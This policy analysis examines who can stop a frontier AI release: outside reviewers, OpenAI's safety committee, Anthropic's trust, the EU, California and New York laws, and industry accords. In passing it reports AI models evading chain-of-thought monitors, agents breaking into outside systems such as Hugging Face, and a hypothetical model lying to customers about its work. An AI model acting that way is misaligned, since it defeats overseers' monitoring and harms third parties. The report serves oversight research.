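Few organisations are qualified to do this work, but it wouldn't take many people. The DeepMind review took about four person-months. If five developers each released six important models a year, reviewing one safety case for every model would take 120 person-months, or ten people working full time for a year. Examining internal evidence and questioning staff would take several times as many. Developers and governments could easily afford that, so the harder problem is finding people who understand these models and don't hope to work for the companies that make them. A waiting period before evaluators can join a developer would help reduce this conflict of interest, but it would also make evaluators harder to recruit.

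Delay also depends partly on staffing. The six DeepMind reviewers worked one day a week, and could have finished in about 13 working days if they had worked full time. Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks in November, so some companies can clearly accept a wait of that length. Embedded evaluators could do much of their work during training. However, the DeepMind review was only a first round, and a developer that answered its criticisms would need time for another.

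Making reviewers independent of the companies will be harder. METR's account of its work at OpenAI shows that even an unpaid reviewer can feel pressure, because an organisation that offends a developer may lose future access. Daily contact inside the company could make this worse. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators and having colleagues from outside the company check their findings. Guaranteed access would help more, since a developer could not then withdraw access to punish a harsh report. In Gujarat the researchers also assigned auditors at random and rechecked their readings, but neither proposal for AI developers requires random assignment.

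Developers can reasonably ask for secrecy in some cases, because a detailed account of a monitoring flaw could help an attacker or a rival. The narrow right to redact handles this fairly well as long as the evaluators decide whether information is sensitive or just embarrassing, but the restriction does little if the developer decides.

Review could also become a formality. METR's reviews have not so far, since they led Anthropic to correct its evidence and repair its monitors. But no review by METR or the DeepMind team is known to have delayed a model, and Barrett and colleagues warn that a company can treat a safety case as paperwork without its leaders understanding the risks. Embedded evaluators could take a serious concern to the board but could not stop a release themselves. Charnock and colleagues compare them with federal inspectors in American meat plants, who have much more power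 because a plant may not slaughter animals for human food without an inspector present.

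## Boards, laws and agreements that could stop a release

Evaluators who work inside an AI company can take a serious concern to its board, but that helps only if the board is able and willing to stop a release. *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) defines control of an AI system as requiring someone who can notice that something is badly wrong, object to the decision, shut the system down and reverse course, and who stands to lose something if they fail to act. Under the paper's proposed test, a company that claims to have such a person should be able to give a name, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tested. Hardly any of the boards, laws and agreements now in place have all four.

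### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In October 2025 OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The committee can do this even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

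This power suits alignment issues well because the committee can act on a worrying finding that no threshold covers. The memorandum also requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. In the earlier arithmetic, they would have to use society's gains and losses instead of the company's.

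Directors may find that hard to do. Fortune (2025) reported that the three members other than the chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on OpenAI's board. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two directors, including Kolter, had to sit only on the nonprofit's board within a year. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by lawyers from two advocacy groups critical of the conversion, found in September that OpenAI had not yet named the second. OpenAI had appointed two new directors to both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

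The committee may also lack information and staff. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same safety information as its board, but this doesn't help if managers don't tell the board about a problem. The members are part-time, and the advocates found no public sign of staff dedicated to supporting them. The memorandum requires OpenAI to supply the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. But the two boards have nearly the same members, so such a disagreement may never arise.

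In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell reporters whether the committee had ever halted a release. Six months later, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, he said that it had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had held up other models. The committee can therefore delay releases in practice, but outsiders don't know which models it delayed, for how long, or whether an alignment issue was the reason. Kolter reported no pushback, which could mean that managers respect the committee or that it has not yet tried to delay a launch they badly wanted.

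Kolter testified in May 2026, so neither request could have been about GPT-6.1 Astra or the halts that followed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the break-in, but the advocates could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about the warning signs. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity by agents to a test and advised that stopping it "was not required". A part-time committee can't correct a decision like that unless someone is required to alert it.

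The committee's right to approve safety decisions depends on a contract that OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the right would continue after a share listing. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not list its shares until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### Anthropic's trust

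Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the company's directors, has less direct power over a release. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes five voting trustees who serve a purpose rather than particular beneficiaries and receive advance notice of some important board actions. This notice gives them time to object but does not let them veto the action.

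The trust must approve decisions that rest heavily on marginal risk, so it can block a release that Anthropic justifies largely by pointing to its rivals, but not one that Anthropic justifies by calling the risk low. Trustees who disagreed with that second kind of release would have to replace directors, who could then overrule the chief executive. The power to replace directors is a serious threat to a company that keeps making bad decisions, but using it takes too long to stop a release planned for the following week.

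Anthropic says the trust's membership reflects a recognition that AI will affect global health, international security and society as a whole. Trustees with backgrounds in these areas can judge what is at stake, but they would probably need Anthropic's staff to explain what the results of an alignment test mean. There is no public evidence that the trust has ever delayed a model.

### What the laws require

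Regulators have fewer ties to the companies, but only the European Commission has a clear power to keep a model off the market.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Commission can enforce since August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Must a company follow its own framework? | Yes, if it signed the Code | Yes | Yes |
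| Whistleblower protection | Yes, under general EU law | Yes, for staff who work on the most serious risks | None of its own |
| Can a regulator block a release? | Yes, by restricting or withdrawing a model | No | No |
| Largest fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The ban would have let courts help set the threshold for halting a release, although they would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant.

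The state fines are tiny next to the cost of delay. In the invented example at the start, four weeks of delay cost $0.5 billion, so a $1 million fine costs as much as a delay of about 80 minutes. European fines are much larger. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $67 billion at an annual rate, and 3% of that is $2 billion, the cost of 16 weeks of delay.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, explain in advance how they will judge whether risks are acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified.

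This comes close to a pre-committed criterion, but the company still writes the criterion itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to satisfy both the Code and SB 53, leaves the company a lot of discretion. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" unless it adds enough safeguards. It decides whether a model has crossed a threshold partly by "holistic judgment", and it says only that it "may solicit" input from outside experts.

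The document includes three tiers for loss of control. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection, including by people monitoring its chain of thought. GPT-6 Astra may be approaching this tier, since it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors when told to. But OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and does not list the safeguards each one requires.

OpenAI's framework also covers only severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion. It probably wouldn't cover a model that routinely lies to customers about its work, or most of the alignment issues that developers have found.

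The Commission is also likely to act late. It does not license models before launch, and companies send it their safety reports around the time a model goes on sale. It would therefore usually have to withdraw a model that customers already use, which it has not publicly done. Its powers over internal use are less certain, because some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers the tests in which models broke into outside systems.

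### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent test of SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "High" for hacking ability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour in such a model, and that OpenAI had released it without them. If the allegation is true, OpenAI broke its own framework and therefore the law.

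OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model combined High hacking ability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods, and GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that autonomy in indirect tests. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

No court or regulator has publicly decided who was right. Seven months later, Not For Private Gain still described the violation as something that "some have claimed". Staff of Encode, which had criticised the release, helped write the paper, so it would probably have mentioned any penalty. The case shows that a law binding a company to its own words is weak when the words are ambiguous and nobody rules on them, because the company can choose a reading after it has seen the model's results.

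Three months after the complaint, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under SB 53. The advocates call it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. It omits the rule to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level, and it applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases to the public. OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. In December 2025, Anthropic had similarly published a separate compliance framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy.

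### Should the law bind companies to their promises?

If the law holds companies to their promises, they have a reason to promise less. OpenAI's modest legal framework is evidence of this, though it could also be modest because OpenAI wanted one document to fit two sets of rules. Without legal enforcement, companies can drop a promise when it becomes burdensome. Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause is a good example.

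Suppose that promising to pause brings a company $0.3 billion in goodwill, recruits and customers, and that there is a 20% chance it will have to carry out a pause costing $2 billion. The company would make a non-binding promise and break it if a pause were needed. It would refuse to make a binding one, because the expected cost of $0.4 billion exceeds the benefit. It might still accept a binding promise to pause for six weeks, which would cost $0.75 billion if carried out, for an expected cost of $0.15 billion. Binding promises would therefore be smaller, but companies would keep them, which is better than breaking larger ones.

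The argument for not making promises legally binding is that companies sometimes keep them anyway. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards when only its own policy required them. A voluntary policy can also include experimental rules that lawyers would not approve in a binding document, which is useful while nobody knows how to write a good alignment threshold. Companies may be able to keep one document for experimental rules and another for binding commitments, but outsiders can then easily mistake the voluntary promises for the enforceable ones.

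Legislators can reduce this problem by setting minimum requirements, so that a company cannot escape a duty by promising less. The EU has partly done this through the Code. Legislators could also restrict when companies change their rules. OpenAI's framework allows it to publish the reasons for a material change up to 30 days afterwards, so it could weaken a rule and release a model before explaining why. If a weaker rule applied only to models whose training began after the change, a company could still correct mistakes in its rules, but loosening a rule would not help it release a model it had already tested.

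### Companies' lobbying on audits

Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, accused technology companies of calling for restraint while paying lobbyists to prevent it. According to Axios, he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

OpenAI's public position is different. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, a post by the company's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026) lists the audits proposed in Massachusetts among the measures OpenAI has supported. Lehane also endorses two California bills, one to designate qualified assessors and the other to set standards for AI auditors. As Lehane describes them, neither bill would itself require a developer to hire an auditor. Lehane admits that OpenAI had not previously backed some of the bills it now supports. The company may therefore have opposed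 audits earlier and changed its mind, or it may have supported them in principle while trying to weaken the details.

Lehane says he prefers federal audits because Congress could set consistent standards for auditors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. This is a fair point, since an auditor with poor security could leak a model, and several incompatible audits would waste the time of the few people able to do them. But a company that opposes state audits while it waits for a federal law also avoids being audited in the meantime. OpenAI's support for the state bills in September, before Congress had acted, weakens the suspicion that this was its motive.

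### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). According to Basu, the one-page pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", so nobody can enforce it in court. The pact refers vaguely to future laws, and Dario Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

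The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to dates in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
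| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

By McKee's test, the accord now has dates, though none for the auditors to finish their work. It sets no number that a model must meet and gives no one the power to stop a model. The companies also hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did.

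A weak check may become stronger later. McKee studied fifty older mechanisms for controlling risky decisions and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. An auditor hired in December could become a serious check if a later law gave auditors a right to see evidence and a duty to report what they find.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has proposed a law that would let the government stop a release. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. According to The Next Web, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. The law would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording was not precise enough.

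That standard is very hard to meet with an alignment finding, since the evidence is usually ambiguous and the company holds most of it. If a court required the government to show that catastrophe was more likely than not, the legal threshold would be above 50%, whereas society in the earlier example would want to halt at 5%. A government could also rarely prove that a hidden tendency would cause harm imminently rather than at some unknown time.

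A high standard of proof for blocking a release protects companies from political interference. An administration that could block any model it called dangerous might use that power against companies it disliked. Anthropic has reason to worry about this because its CEO, Dario Amodei, is unpopular with Trump's supporters. A court could order a short delay on weaker evidence but require stronger proof for a longer one, which would limit the damage from delaying a safe model or allowing the release of a dangerous one.

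### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

OpenAI would prefer that developers agree on common limits. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and international standards. On November 30, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. Such an agreement could greatly reduce the competitive disadvantage of halting, because rivals bound by it would have to halt at the same point.

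OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of 1 in 5 has a perplexity of 5, and better models have lower scores. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could cheat on a perplexity limit. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because a single probability of zero makes the whole product of probabilities zero. Less obvious tricks would also work. Suppose a model with a perplexity of 5 is changed to give one word in every hundred a probability of 1 in 10^30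 and predicts the rest as before. Its perplexity rises to 9.8, so it looks much weaker than it is.

Auditors could catch crude cheating by reading the training code and data. But Larsen and colleagues add that it may be unclear what counts as cheating if a company changes how it trains its models. Companies could also keep making progress in later stages of training, which the limit doesn't cover. And they could save up better training methods, then advance very quickly when the limit was lifted or a company broke it.

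They would still welcome the limit, because it would slow development and others could improve the standard later. But they want a reasonable third party to apply it, and Pachocki does not name one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* identifies the same gap in the wider proposal, which does not establish who would review the evidence or could require a pause. If each company judged its own compliance, it would have the same conflict of interest as it does under a safety framework, and a company that suspected its rivals of cheating would have an excuse to stop complying.

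### Lawsuits and inquiries

Courts and regulators can also punish a company after a release or a failed test. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The US Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law and demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

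All of this raises what a company expects to lose if it ignores a warning, though none of it stops a model directly. The effect depends on whether the company thinks anyone could prove it had been warned. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the records support that report, they would help California show that the harm was foreseeable, and other companies would have a reason to take such warnings more seriously.

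Lawsuits have also revealed information that no other arrangement has. Kolter testified under oath that the committee had twice asked for a delay, a subject he had earlier refused to discuss with reporters. Lawyers may respond by advising staff to put fewer doubts in writing, which would leave boards and courts with less to go on. California's whistleblower protections offset this a little, because employees can report what they know even if nobody wrote it down.
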